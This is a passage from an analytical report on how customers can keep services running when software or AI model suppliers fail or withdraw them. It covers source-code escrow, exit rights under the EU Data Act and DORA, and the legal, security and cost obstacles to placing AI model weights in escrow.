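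The seller's programmers know the code best, but licenses usually forbid the customer to hire them. Westermeier proposes that the seller waive that ban if the code is released from escrow. He also suggests depositing a video in which the programmers explain the code, since even a skilled outsider may be unable to understand a complex system in a reasonable time. The waiver is useful, though the best programmers may have found other jobs by the time the customer tries to hire them.

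In IDM's *New survey shows 55% of critical software applications do not meet expectations*, Iron Mountain presents a source-code release as a way to keep an unsupported product running until the customer finds a replacement. The benefits office, for example, could pay one contractor to update the tax rates for a year while it runs a tender for a new payroll system.

### The case that escrow is futile

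Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow: An Exercise in Futility?*, argues that customers may not need escrow because software has a short life, escrowed code is rarely released, and open-source programs already give customers the code. Escrow agents also limit their liability and offer weak guarantees of confidentiality.

The weakest of these arguments is that releases are rare. House fires are rare too, which lowers the price of fire insurance more than the value of having it. The short life of software matters for a word processor, which a customer can replace in a week, but less for a payroll system that has run for ten years. Mezrich's point about open source is right where a suitable open program exists. His complaint about agents is probably the most serious, because if an agent loses or leaks the deposit, the injured party may recover only a small part of its losses.

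Independent figures on how often releases succeed are hard to find. Iron Mountain's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes a publishing business whose software developer ran out of money and closed. The software brought in a good share of the publisher's income, so the publisher turned to the escrowed code to maintain the product and keep selling it. This is evidence that a release can be useful, but escrow firms choose which cases to publicize and have no reason to advertise failures, such as code that wouldn't compile.

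Suppose one deposit in three is complete, as Iron Mountain's 66% implies, and each of the other conditions (a recognized event, a legal right and capable people) is met nine times in ten. If these chances are independent, escrow works in about one case in four. If verification raised the share of complete deposits to nine in ten, escrow would work in about two cases in three. This calculation is rough, because the nine-in-ten figures are invented and a missing document won't always make escrow fail, but it suggests that Mezrich's title fits an unverified deposit much better than a verified one.

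### Leverage and commitment

Defenders of escrow reply that it can be useful even if the code is never released. Raymond observes that customers see escrow as leverage when they are unhappy with a seller's support, and that sellers dislike it for the same reason. The threat doesn't depend much on the customer's programming skills, because the seller loses some control of its secrets once anyone outside the company has the code.

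The threat of releasing the code is weaker when the seller can delay release for months by objecting than when it has agreed to release the code on demand. The threat also disappears if the seller has already gone out of business. As leverage, escrow therefore protects a customer from neglect but does little if the seller collapses.

Escrow can also help a seller win business. A young company that deposits its code has something to lose if it abandons its customers, so buyers have a reason to trust it. Kesslen and Satlin, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud*, write that sellers of installed software often include escrow in their standard terms, which makes negotiations smoother. They are lawyers describing the deals they see and offer no data on whether sellers that agree to escrow then provide better support.

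Sellers with the most bargaining power are the least likely to agree to escrow. Raymond says the pressure to accept it is greatest when a small developer is selling to a large company. VITA's *Software access, ownership and license issues that may arise*, part of Virginia's state guidance for public buyers, says large contractors are less likely to offer escrow and that it usually doesn't suit off-the-shelf software.

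### Software that runs as an online service

Classic escrow can tolerate slow release decisions because the installed program keeps running. Kesslen and Satlin note that release terms often require the seller to have been closed for 30 to 60 days. The payroll program could keep running that long. But if the benefits office's case-management product ran on the supplier's servers and went offline, a 60-day wait would include about 43 working days, and 344,000 letters would go unread before the agent could release anything.

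The customer of an online service also lacks the working system and its own data, which are on servers that the seller rents from a cloud company. That company may switch the servers off if the seller stops paying. Escrow agents have therefore extended their services. Escrow London, for example, offers to hold the login details for the seller's cloud account and to alert the customer if the seller misses a hosting payment. Other agents also hold copies of the data and the running system.

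| Addition to classic escrow | What the customer gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data and running system | A basis for rebuilding the service | Work done since the last copy is missing |
| Login details for the cloud account | A way into the live system | Other customers may share the same system |
| Alert about missed hosting payments | Time to react | Somebody still has to pay the host |
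| Standby system that is ready to run | A quick takeover | The cost may be too high |
| Another developer on retainer | People who can run the service | No suitable developer may exist |

In SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment* (2017), the British lawyer Paul Berwin describes an escrow scheme for a client that sold software. A regulator wanted the client's customers to have uninterrupted access to their data. The escrow agent, NCC Group, could hold a snapshot of the system and update it from time to time, but couldn't keep a live copy.

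Berwin's solution added a fifth party to the seller, customer, host and escrow agent: another software developer that already knew the platform. This developer received a retainer and a license to the code, and could take over the seller's contracts if the seller failed. The host held several months' fees in advance to keep the servers on in the meantime. Berwin thought the scheme would work but acknowledged that nobody had tested it in a real failure.

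Public bodies also use escrow. A tender document from Bevolkingsonderzoek Nederland, the Dutch public health screening organization, includes a draft escrow agreement for an online service. The agreement names four parties, including a second supplier.

Kesslen and Satlin doubt that these additions would always help, because moving an application, its data and its hosting in an emergency could do more damage than the outage. A rehearsal would show whether they are right in a particular case. The benefits office could ask for a yearly rehearsal in which someone other than the supplier starts the case-management system from the deposit and processes a day's letters.

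The rehearsal would soon show what the deposit lacked. Kesslen and Satlin point out that a seller may have no right to deposit other companies' software that its service relies on. The office's supplier could deposit its own code and the instructions it sends with each letter, but it has never had the model's weights. Whoever took over the service would still have to get the summaries from the provider or a host.

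## Exit rights in cloud law and contracts

An exit right, granted by law or contract, lets a customer take its data and leave a supplier, with help in the transition. Unlike escrow, which helps a customer whose supplier has failed, it binds a supplier that is still in business and would rather keep the customer. An exit right has four parts, and a contract can grant some without the others.

- Notice sets how long one side must wait after announcing that it wants to end the contract.
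- Return of data gives the customer its records in a form that other software can read.
- Transition help is the old supplier's work on the move, such as explaining file formats to the new supplier.
- Continued service keeps the old system running until the new one is ready.

Continued service matters most to the benefits office. If the old model keeps summarizing letters during the 16 weeks of tests, no backlog builds up. Returning all the office's old letters and summaries on the day the model stops would still leave 8,000 new letters a day unread.

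### The EU Data Act's timetable

The European Union's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since September 12, 2025. One chapter gives customers of cloud services a right to switch to another provider or to their own computers. It protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so an office in Lisbon has the right and an office in London doesn't. The contract has to include these steps:

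1. The customer tells the provider that it wants to leave. The provider can't make it wait more than two months before the move begins.
2. The move takes no more than 30 calendar days. Meanwhile the provider has to give reasonable help, keep the service running and warn the customer of known risks to continuity.
3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider has 14 working days from the request to explain why and propose a longer period, up to seven months.
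4. The customer can extend the move once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
5. After the move, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The provider then erases it.

If the benefits office gives notice on the day it starts testing a replacement, it will have two months and 30 days, or about 13 weeks, to switch. That is three weeks less than it needs, and without an extension, about 120,000 letters would go unread. The office can extend the move by three weeks or finish its tests before it gives notice.

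The timetable is less useful when the provider wants to end the service. The two-month limit applies to how long a provider can hold on to a departing customer, but the switching chapter sets no minimum warning before a provider withdraws a model.

The office shouldn't count on the chapter to keep a model available past its retirement date. A customer could ask to switch as soon as the retirement notice arrived, extend the move to 16 weeks and insist on continued service. But the provider only has to continue the services "under the contract", and a typical contract for hosted models lets it retire them. The provider could reply that it has met this obligation because its newer models are still available, and its argument looks stronger than the customer's.

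### Charges and functional equivalence

Until January 12, 2027, a cloud provider may charge a departing customer only what the switch costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for the switch at all, including for transferring the data out. If a customer stays and also uses a second provider, the first may still charge for transfers at cost.

This helps companies with huge archives much more than it helps the benefits office. If a letter and its instructions take up about 8 kilobytes, a year's letters come to about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Almost none of the office's $600,000 switching cost would have been transfer fees.

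The Act still allows proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. If the office's supplier ended a contract worth $5,900 a month with 24 months left, and the penalty was half the remaining fees, the supplier would owe $70,800. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, it is unclear whether a customer can demand an early end to a fixed-term contract or only the transfer of its data.

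Under the Act, functional equivalence means that after a switch, the new service delivers a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for the features both services share. The benefits office wants something close to this from a replacement model. But only infrastructure services, which rent out basic servers, storage and networks, have to help customers achieve it, and they don't have to rebuild the customer's system at the new provider.

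Providers of platforms and finished software have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow EU technical standards once the Commission has listed them. Where no standard exists, they must export the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. The European Commission's non-binding *FAQ Data Act* (2026) confirms that these providers do not have to help rebuild the service elsewhere.

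### Proposed changes to the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU data laws. For contracts signed by September 12, 2025, it would exempt two groups of non-infrastructure services from most switching duties: those the provider has largely adapted to a particular customer, and those from small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies. The limits on switching charges would still apply. Either exemption could easily cover the benefits office's software supplier.

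*Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete both exemptions. The drafts warn of long-lasting lock-in and of providers relabeling standard products as custom-made. The cutoff date limits the relabeling risk, because a provider could relabel old contracts but couldn't create new exempt ones.

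The Council, where member governments negotiate, was due to settle its position in late June 2026. It dropped the item after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech industry association AAVIT. Industry groups didn't expect Parliament to settle its position before early 2027, so the present rules will probably last well into that year.

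National authorities enforce the Act, and enforcement has been slow to start. Germany's law making its Federal Network Agency the enforcer took effect only on May 30, 2026, more than eight months after the switching rules did.

### Whether the Act covers a hosted model

The Act doesn't mention foundation models. It covers services that let customers share a provider's computers and software over a network, as long as those resources are "configurable, scalable and elastic" and customers can set them up with little help. A model API fits most of this description, because customers open an account, send as many requests as they need and share the servers.

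The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Act is hard to read as excluding a metered API sold to businesses, because these customers are in substance buying computing. He thinks the case for coverage is even stronger for models on large cloud platforms such as Amazon's. He would probably exclude ordinary consumer chatbots. The Commission's answers distinguish customers of a cloud service from people who use one to listen to music, and a chatbot user is more like the listener.

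The opposing argument is that an API customer buys answers too, since it can choose a model but can't configure the machines. The Act's introductory text weakens this argument by counting software and applications as computing resources. Gauci's reading is therefore more convincing for direct customers, but only a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would settle the question. Greenberg Traurig describes the scope as contested, especially for resellers and online software.

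The benefits office would also have no switching right against the model provider, because its contract is with the software supplier. It could use the Act to leave the supplier's case-management product, and the supplier could use the Act to leave the model provider. But the Act does not give the office a clear right to keep the product and change only the model inside, because the rule on separating bundled services covers infrastructure.

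### Prompts, logs and fine-tuned models

Exportable data means the customer's input and output, plus metadata generated by its use of the service. Providers can hold back anything protected by their own or someone else's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. Customers can also take digital assets, such as applications and settings, if they have a right to use them that doesn't depend on the contract they are leaving. The table applies these definitions to a supplier leaving a model provider. It is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on these items.

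| Item | Exportable? | Use with another provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and prompts | Yes, as input | Work after testing and adjustment |
| Summaries | Yes, as output | Examples for comparing the new model with the old |
| Usage logs | Mostly, as metadata | Show volumes and past errors |
| Fine-tuning examples | Yes, as input | Can train a new model |
| Fine-tuned weights | Probably not | None without the original model |
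| Original weights and safety classifiers | No | None |

Gauci writes that the Act gives no route to training data, weights or "model outputs as such". He is right about the weights, but his claim about outputs relies on a passage about information that proprietary algorithms infer. The definition for switching expressly includes output data, so the office should be able to export its old summaries.

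The fine-tuned weights are harder to classify. The customer's examples helped to produce them, so they could count as data generated by the customer's use of the service. But they consist of changes to the provider's secret weights, and the Act doesn't require a provider to hand over trade secrets. Even if a provider released only the changes, the customer couldn't use them without the model they modify.

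The supplier wrote the prompts, the instructions that go with each letter, so it could claim them as its trade secret when the benefits office leaves. The office should settle who owns them before it signs the contract.

The right to export data is of little use to a direct API customer, which sends each prompt and receives each answer itself and so can save both. Cloud law developed around customers whose records were on someone else's servers. A customer that leaves a hosted model can't replace the way that model turns a letter into a summary, because the provider keeps the weights. The office could move 2.5 million old letters and summaries to a rival in an afternoon, and the rival's model might still omit deadlines that the old one included.

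### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022)), places additional duties on banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. The Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers leave, and DORA requires these companies to be prepared to do so.

Article 28 of DORA (European Union, 2022) requires a bank to be able to end a technology contract that supports critical or important functions without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. The bank must have a documented exit plan that is "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data out. These duties could cover a model that screens payments for fraud, but not one that drafts invitations to staff events.

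DORA also requires contract terms that cover most of an exit right. The contract must ensure that the bank gets its data back in an accessible format, even if the supplier becomes insolvent, and must set out termination rights and notice periods. For critical or important functions, it must also provide an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves. DORA doesn't specify the length of this period, so a bank whose tests take 16 weeks has to negotiate for that much time.

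Almost any hosted model that a bank uses regularly will count as a technology service under DORA. The hard part is testing the exit plan. A good test would send a full day's complaints through the replacement model with the original switched off. A test that checked only the contract, the data export and whether a second provider would take the bank's business would miss the most likely failure, which is that the new model interprets customers' complaints differently from the old one.

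A plan that names the same provider's next model as the alternative would be weak. It would help when the provider retires one model, but not when the provider cuts the bank off.

DORA also lets European supervisors designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly, including by inspecting them and recommending changes. PwC Legal (2026) advises banks to check the published list and expects supervisors to question banks that depend heavily on a few of the listed suppliers. This oversight may make a supplier more reliable, but the bank still has to write and test its own exit plan.

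### Critical third parties in Britain

The UK Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. Oversight of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle began on July 13, 2026, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

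Reuters' *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026) describes the aim as reducing the risks of cyberattacks and outages, which is different from making suppliers easier to leave. However, the regulators require designated suppliers to prepare for the orderly end of their most important services, including transfer and the return of clients' assets. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

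The British and European regimes therefore both oversee the supplier but leave the exit plan to the bank. The main difference for a customer is the Data Act, which gives a bank in Paris switching rights that a bank in London lacks.

Both regimes also have a gap for hosted models. When a British bank uses Claude through Amazon, regulators directly oversee Amazon. Unless the Treasury also designates Anthropic, they have no direct oversight of that company, which decides when to retire the model. They could press Amazon to recover quickly from an outage, but not to keep serving a model that Anthropic had withdrawn.

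### Whether exit plans work

The best figures come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks and collects their records of outsourcing contracts every year. Hogan Lovells' *ECB warns of the risks of increased reliance on outsourcing* summarizes what banks reported in 2023 about external contracts for critical functions.

| Finding | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
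| Concern time-critical activities | About 50% |
| Bank couldn't bring the work back in-house | About 20% |
| Break the relevant regulations | More than 10% |
| Bank couldn't replace the supplier | About 5% |

The estimate that banks could replace the supplier in about 95% of these contracts is largely their own judgment, and a bank that has never tried to leave has little to base it on. In Zapier's survey of American executives, most of those who had tried to change AI vendor didn't find it smooth, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. Even a replaceable supplier may take too long to replace, which matters for the half of contracts that are time-critical.

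Dependence on the cloud has grown. Nearly all the banks the ECB supervises have cloud contracts for critical functions, and their average annual spending on cloud services rose from €50.2 million in its 2023 analysis to about €57 million in its 2024 analysis.

Supervisors have begun to look at the plans more closely. The ECB's (2025) guide to cloud outsourcing reported deficiencies in how banks outsource technology and told banks to fix them. KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* describes DORA inspections in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece that examine exit strategies and focus on how well banks' safeguards work in practice. The ECB also plans to review how prepared banks are for cloud disruptions, according to Management Solutions, a consultancy. These inspections could produce much better evidence than the registers, but supervisors rarely publish what they find at individual banks.

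The Pentagon's removal of Claude is probably the closest thing to a public test of leaving a hosted model. The military expected to need about seven months, with the old model running throughout. Under the Data Act, the standard transition is 30 days, and seven months is the longest a provider can propose. The Pentagon's systems were unusually complicated, so a smaller organization might be quicker, but the Pentagon's estimate suggests that 30 days is better suited to moving files than to replacing a model.

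### What model providers' terms offer

The Data Act's switching rules apply when a customer decides to leave, but a provider's standard terms matter more when the provider ends the service. The table compares the Act with the published terms and retirement policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Part of the exit right | Data Act, when the customer leaves | Anthropic and OpenAI, when the provider withdraws |
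|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customer waits two months at most | Anthropic: 30 days to end a standard contract, 60 to retire a public model. OpenAI: six months for most models, with exceptions |
| Return of data | All exportable data, with at least 30 days to collect it | No right to a hosted model's weights. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop with the original model |
| Transition help | Reasonable assistance and open interfaces | Recommended replacements, usually the company's own newer models |
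| Continued service | Until the move is complete | Until the stated date, or less if Anthropic suspends access |

The providers' terms are weakest on continued service. Anthropic's 30 days would leave the benefits office 12 weeks (60 working days) short, and the backlog would reach 480,000 letters in that time. The help providers offer also favors staying, because a company that recommends its own successor model has no reason to explain how its model differs from a rival's.

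A large customer can negotiate better terms. The benefits office should ask its supplier for at least 16 weeks of continued service after either side ends the contract or the model's retirement is announced. It should also ask for monthly copies of its letters, summaries and test results, ownership of the prompts, and a few days of the supplier's time to brief a successor. Monthly copies are safer than a promise to hand everything over at the end, when the supplier may be short of staff or money.

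The supplier can't keep a model running after the provider withdraws it, so the supplier may refuse to promise 16 weeks. It could make the promise more safely by checking the notice period for that model and buying it through a host that gives longer notice, such as Amazon.

Even a generous exit clause works only if the provider is able and allowed to perform it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, no transition period in a customer's contract could have kept the model running. A customer might have claimed compensation if its contract allowed it, but the money would not have replaced the service. The customer could have kept using the model only if it had a copy of the weights and the right to run them.

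## Escrow for model weights

Escrow for model weights would give a customer conditional access to a model without making its weights public. The provider would deposit a named model's weights with a third party under a contract that lists release events, such as the provider's insolvency or the model's retirement. If one of these events occurred, the third party would either give the customer a copy of the weights or run the model for the customer.

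An escrow contract can give the customer a copy of the weights or only the model's answers. A customer with a copy can leak it or use it for something the provider forbids, while one that only receives answers can do little more than it could before.

The proposal works only if all of these premises are true:

1. The deposit includes everything that shapes the model's behavior.
2. The deposit stays current, although providers replace their models often.
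3. Someone can check that the deposited model is the one the provider serves.
4. The third party can protect the weights from theft.
5. The parties can decide quickly whether a release event has occurred.
6. The customer may lawfully run the model.
7. The customer has the necessary chips and staff.
8. The provider agrees, at a price the customer will pay.

If each of the eight premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 43%. Some of the premises are much less likely than 90%.

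### What the deposit has to contain

What the benefits office gets from a model depends on more than the weights. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that Fable 5 returned in July with a new safety filter but the same weights. An escrow agent holding only the weights would have had identical files before and after. According to the same study, OpenAI tells customers that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

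A provider could also deposit the serving program, the settings, the system prompt and the classifiers, since these are all files. The classifiers are usually small models with their own weights. The office's software supplier could add the instructions it sends with each letter. That would probably be enough for summarizing letters, because the task doesn't need web search or other tools that run on the provider's servers.

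Providers may be more reluctant to part with the serving program than with an old model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the US research institute RAND, distinguishes a model's weights, which are a single digital object, from the know-how behind it, which is spread over source code, documents and people. A serving program contains some of that know-how, which stays valuable after the model is out of date. The provider could keep the program secret by converting the weights to a format that a free, public program can run. Someone would have to do the conversion for every deposit, and the converted model might answer slightly differently.

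The office can accept small differences from the live model, as long as the deposited model passes the same tests the office used to approve the live one. It can run those tests on the deposit before anything goes wrong.

### Keeping up with new models

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examine 22 model retirements at three providers and find a median of 16.45 months between release and retirement, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. The list covers only models with a retirement date, so it probably understates how long models last. Still, at the median rate the office would go through three or four models in a five-year contract, and a deposit that nobody renewed would soon cover a model the office no longer used.

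Keeping an escrow deposit up to date is less of a problem for model weights than for source code, which changes with every version. The weights of a dated snapshot aren't supposed to change, so the provider would deposit them once, and the office would want the version it had approved even if a newer one existed. The contract could require the provider to deposit each model's weights on the day of its release, so that the office was covered while it was still testing the model.

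Storage isn't a serious cost either. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that keeping a model of several terabytes for thirty years, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000. Accompanying files, such as prompts and filters, need more attention because providers edit them far more often than they release models.

### Checking the deposit against the live model

A provider could deposit the wrong version of a model by mistake, or a cheaper one on purpose. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the live service may also run a different model from the one it names.

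*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a trust that lends out training data could check which model a developer puts into service. The trust gives the developer's cloud company a content hash of the approved weights, and the company refuses to run any weights that don't match it. An escrow agent could do the same with the weights it holds. The check depends on a cloud company that is independent of the developer, so it could work for Claude on Amazon's servers but not for Gemini on Google's own hardware.

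The agent could also run the deposited model for a day, send the same prompts to it and to the live service, and compare the answers with a two-sample test. At $24 an hour for an eight-chip server, an invented but plausible price, the day would cost $576. A significant difference would call for an explanation but wouldn't prove that the provider had cheated. Testing with the office's own letters would be more informative. Clerks could read the deposited model's summaries of the 1,140 letters that the office uses to detect a doubling of omissions, which would also serve as a rehearsal.

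*Proof of Retention* proposes a cheaper method, which it calls strictly safer than escrow because it creates no second copy of the weights. The provider registers a fingerprint of the weight file and then regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still holds the file, which anyone can check without seeing the contents. The post acknowledges that a provider could register and preserve a file of zeros, so an outside auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. The method would support Anthropic's promise to preserve its old weights, but it would not serve as a continuity plan because it gives the customer nothing to run.

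### Theft

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report on protecting model weights is the usual benchmark for security. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five levels of protection, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal groups, and level 5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

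The providers are only partway up this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3. The report relies on two unnamed people for this, but it fits the estimate of a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, who put most leading laboratories between levels 2 and 3. Work on how to reach level 5 is still at the draft stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early version of a standard for that level, was published in May.

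An escrow company would have to guard a file that the best-funded AI companies can't reliably protect from governments. A thief with a one-gigabit internet line could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in a little over two hours.

The strongest reply to concerns about theft is that a stored copy is easier to protect than one in use. The escrow agent could keep the encrypted weights on disks with no network connection and split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing theft from AI servers, explains that live models are more exposed because providers serve them from rented chips and shared data centers in many places, and the files stay unchanged across millions of requests. Providers already accept that risk, and one more offline copy would add little to it.

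Secure storage in escrow protects the weights only until they are released. After that, they would be on the customer's servers, and a benefits office, for example, would have to guard an extremely valuable file alongside its ordinary software. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and AI, observed that developers can't take back weights they have published, because people who have downloaded them can pass them on. A leak from a single customer would have the same effect. A vault or a large cloud company could plausibly keep the weights secure, but most of the customers that would receive copies probably could not.

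### Deciding when to release

*What is AI escrow?*, a guide from the software escrow vendor Codekeeper, suggests release events beyond insolvency. The parties could more easily agree that some of these events had happened than others.

| Suggested release event | How the parties would decide |
|---|---|
| The provider drops the model version | Read the provider's retirement page |
| The price rises by more than an agreed amount | Compare two invoices |
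| The provider replaces the model "without adequate transition time" | Easy only if the contract states a number of weeks |
| Performance falls below agreed benchmarks for a sustained period | Run tests and probably argue about them |

Codekeeper allows the usual time for disputes before release, and a wait of ten working days would leave 80,000 letters unread. If an office had requested Fable 5's weights on Monday, June 15, the first working day of the US ban, it would have received them on June 29 and would still have had to set up its servers. Anthropic restored the model two days after that date. The ban might also have barred the agent from releasing the weights.

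Release on demand would remove the wait, and it is less risky for the provider, enough to be acceptable, if the escrow agent only runs the model instead of handing over copies. An agent that starts the model too early can switch it off again, and the provider can be compensated for a few days' lost revenue.

Even instant release of the weights would help little in most outages. OpenAI's long outage in June 2025 lasted 13 hours in the API, and an escrow agent would have needed some of that time to find chips and load the weights.

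### The right to run the model

Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects only rights that the customer already has when the seller goes bankrupt. The benefits office has no rights to a hosted model, since it has bought only a letter-summarizing service. As with source code, the escrow contract would have to grant a license from the start. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, and secret weights probably qualify, though courts may not have ruled on this yet.

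Creditors would have a reason to fight the release of escrowed weights. The weights could be a failed provider's most valuable asset, and a buyer would pay less for them if an escrow agent had the right to give copies to customers. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, a consultant's briefing, warns that trustees could shut off a failed vendor's service overnight and auction its models. Its evidence is thin, since the one case it cites is an unnamed financial company that lost six terabytes of training data when a vendor closed. But auctioning the models would be consistent with how bankruptcies usually work.

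Export law is a harder obstacle, and escrow makes it worse. When a clerk in London sends a letter to a hosted American model, it is unclear whether the provider has exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. But it says that access to the weights themselves probably is a release. If an escrow agent sent the weights to London, that would be a fairly clear export. Giving them to a US office with foreign engineers could raise the same problem.

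Whether the escrow agent would need an export license depends on controls that keep changing. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that required a license to send any country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025 the official in charge told staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

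The Commerce Department can still act against a single company. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the department can impose a license requirement immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation. It used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026. When it lifted the controls, it reserved the right to bring them back and gave no criteria for doing so, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its new framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred providers from sharing them with foreign governments.

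A provider might deposit the weights in London before any order arrived, but that may not be enough, because US controls can also apply to transfers within a foreign country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which the Commerce Department lifted the license requirement for approved users to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5. An agent in London that handed weights to a London office could be making an in-country transfer. Reddie also writes that the weights of frontier models never leave US territory, so a foreign deposit would be a large step for their makers. This claim may be too strong for older models, since Amazon offered Claude 3 Haiku in its Mumbai and Singapore regions, which suggests that copies ran there.

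Escrow is most likely to be legally workable when the customer, the escrow agent and the provider are in the same country. If an American provider retired a model or became insolvent, an American office could use weights held in the United States without exporting anything. A British office could ask the provider to obtain an export license in advance, but the US government could withdraw it in the kind of dispute that made the office want escrow.

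### Chips and staff

Providers of closed models rarely publish their size, so this estimate uses an open-weight model with one trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the office would need six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Storing the weights at higher or lower precision would change the number of chips.

| Storage per weight | Size of the weights | 192 GB chips needed to hold them |
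|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2,000 GB | 11 |
| One byte | 1,000 GB | 6 |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 3 |

The office would have to approve the half-byte version separately, because of its lower precision.

Six chips have 1,152 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves 152 once the weights are loaded. The model also needs memory for the intermediate results of every letter it is working on at that moment. A standard server with eight such chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves more than half a terabyte. It would probably manage the office's letters, since ten thousand summaries of 300 tokens each come to about 100 tokens a second over an eight-hour day, and a server can work on many letters at once.

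At $24 an hour, the server would cost about $17,500 a month if it ran all the time, roughly three times the $5,900 that the office would pay at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Renting it for eight hours on each of 21 working days would cost about $4,000, less than the current bill, so the cost of chips alone doesn't rule out the idea. That cost would rise with the size of the model. A model with five trillion weights would need 27 chips just to hold it, and therefore four servers.

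A harder problem is that the chips might not be available when the office needed them. If a large provider failed, thousands of customers might look for servers in the same week. In 2025, other hosts couldn't meet the needs of even one customer, Windsurf, at short notice. The office could reserve a server in advance, but keeping it idle would cost about $210,000 a year.

The office would also need engineers who can spread a model across several chips, replace a failed server at night and notice when the answers go wrong. Anthropic's own staff took weeks to find the serving faults of August 2025. A deposit can't supply that experience, because much of it isn't written down, so an ordinary public office couldn't run the model even if it had the weights.

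A customer could use escrowed weights without its own chips and staff if a third party ran the model. Commercial hosts already have both and run open-weight models for their customers. The customer would need only an account and a tested connection.

### Whether a provider would agree

*CloakLM* observes that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and a rival that stole it could serve it at almost no extra cost. A provider that handed over its weights could also no longer enforce its usage rules, so a customer could ignore limits like those Anthropic refused to lift for the Pentagon.

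Providers are unlikely to agree to put their model weights in escrow when they don't yet make much less demanding promises. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no contract that guaranteed a specific model would stay stable or that the provider would announce changes. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but that commitment is in its documentation, which it can rewrite, and not in its commercial terms. State of AI's briefing also concludes that vendors of proprietary models will rarely let the weights leave their control.

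The price of escrow would depend on its form. Suppose a leak would cost the provider $500 million and a deposit adds a 0.1% chance of a leak each year. The provider would want at least $500,000 a year to cover the risk, about seven times what the benefits office would spend on summaries. If a thousand customers shared one deposit and the escrow agent ran the model for them, each would pay $500 a year. If each customer could receive its own copy, the risk would grow with the number of customers, and sharing would save much less. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the harm to others if someone used a leaked model without its safety filters.

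Providers already let cloud companies host their models when the revenue is large enough, so they accept some risk for money. A big buyer, or a group of public buyers acting together, might get a deposit that a single office couldn't. But the escrow agent would probably have to run the model for them. That is the only one of the two forms of escrow that providers might realistically accept, and it could do little against a government order.

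### What firms sell as "AI escrow"

The product called AI escrow mostly covers things other than model weights. According to Codekeeper's product page *AI escrow*, customers can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, because the model stays with the provider. They can deposit prompts, workflows, deployment settings and access details, as well as fine-tuned versions and data they own.

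The rest of Codekeeper's material is less clear. Its guide lists model weights, including the base model's, as part of a complete deposit. The product page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms for its "models" layer and marks that layer as "held". A buyer could easily conclude that the vault would contain Claude. The answer in the page's FAQ is more reliable.

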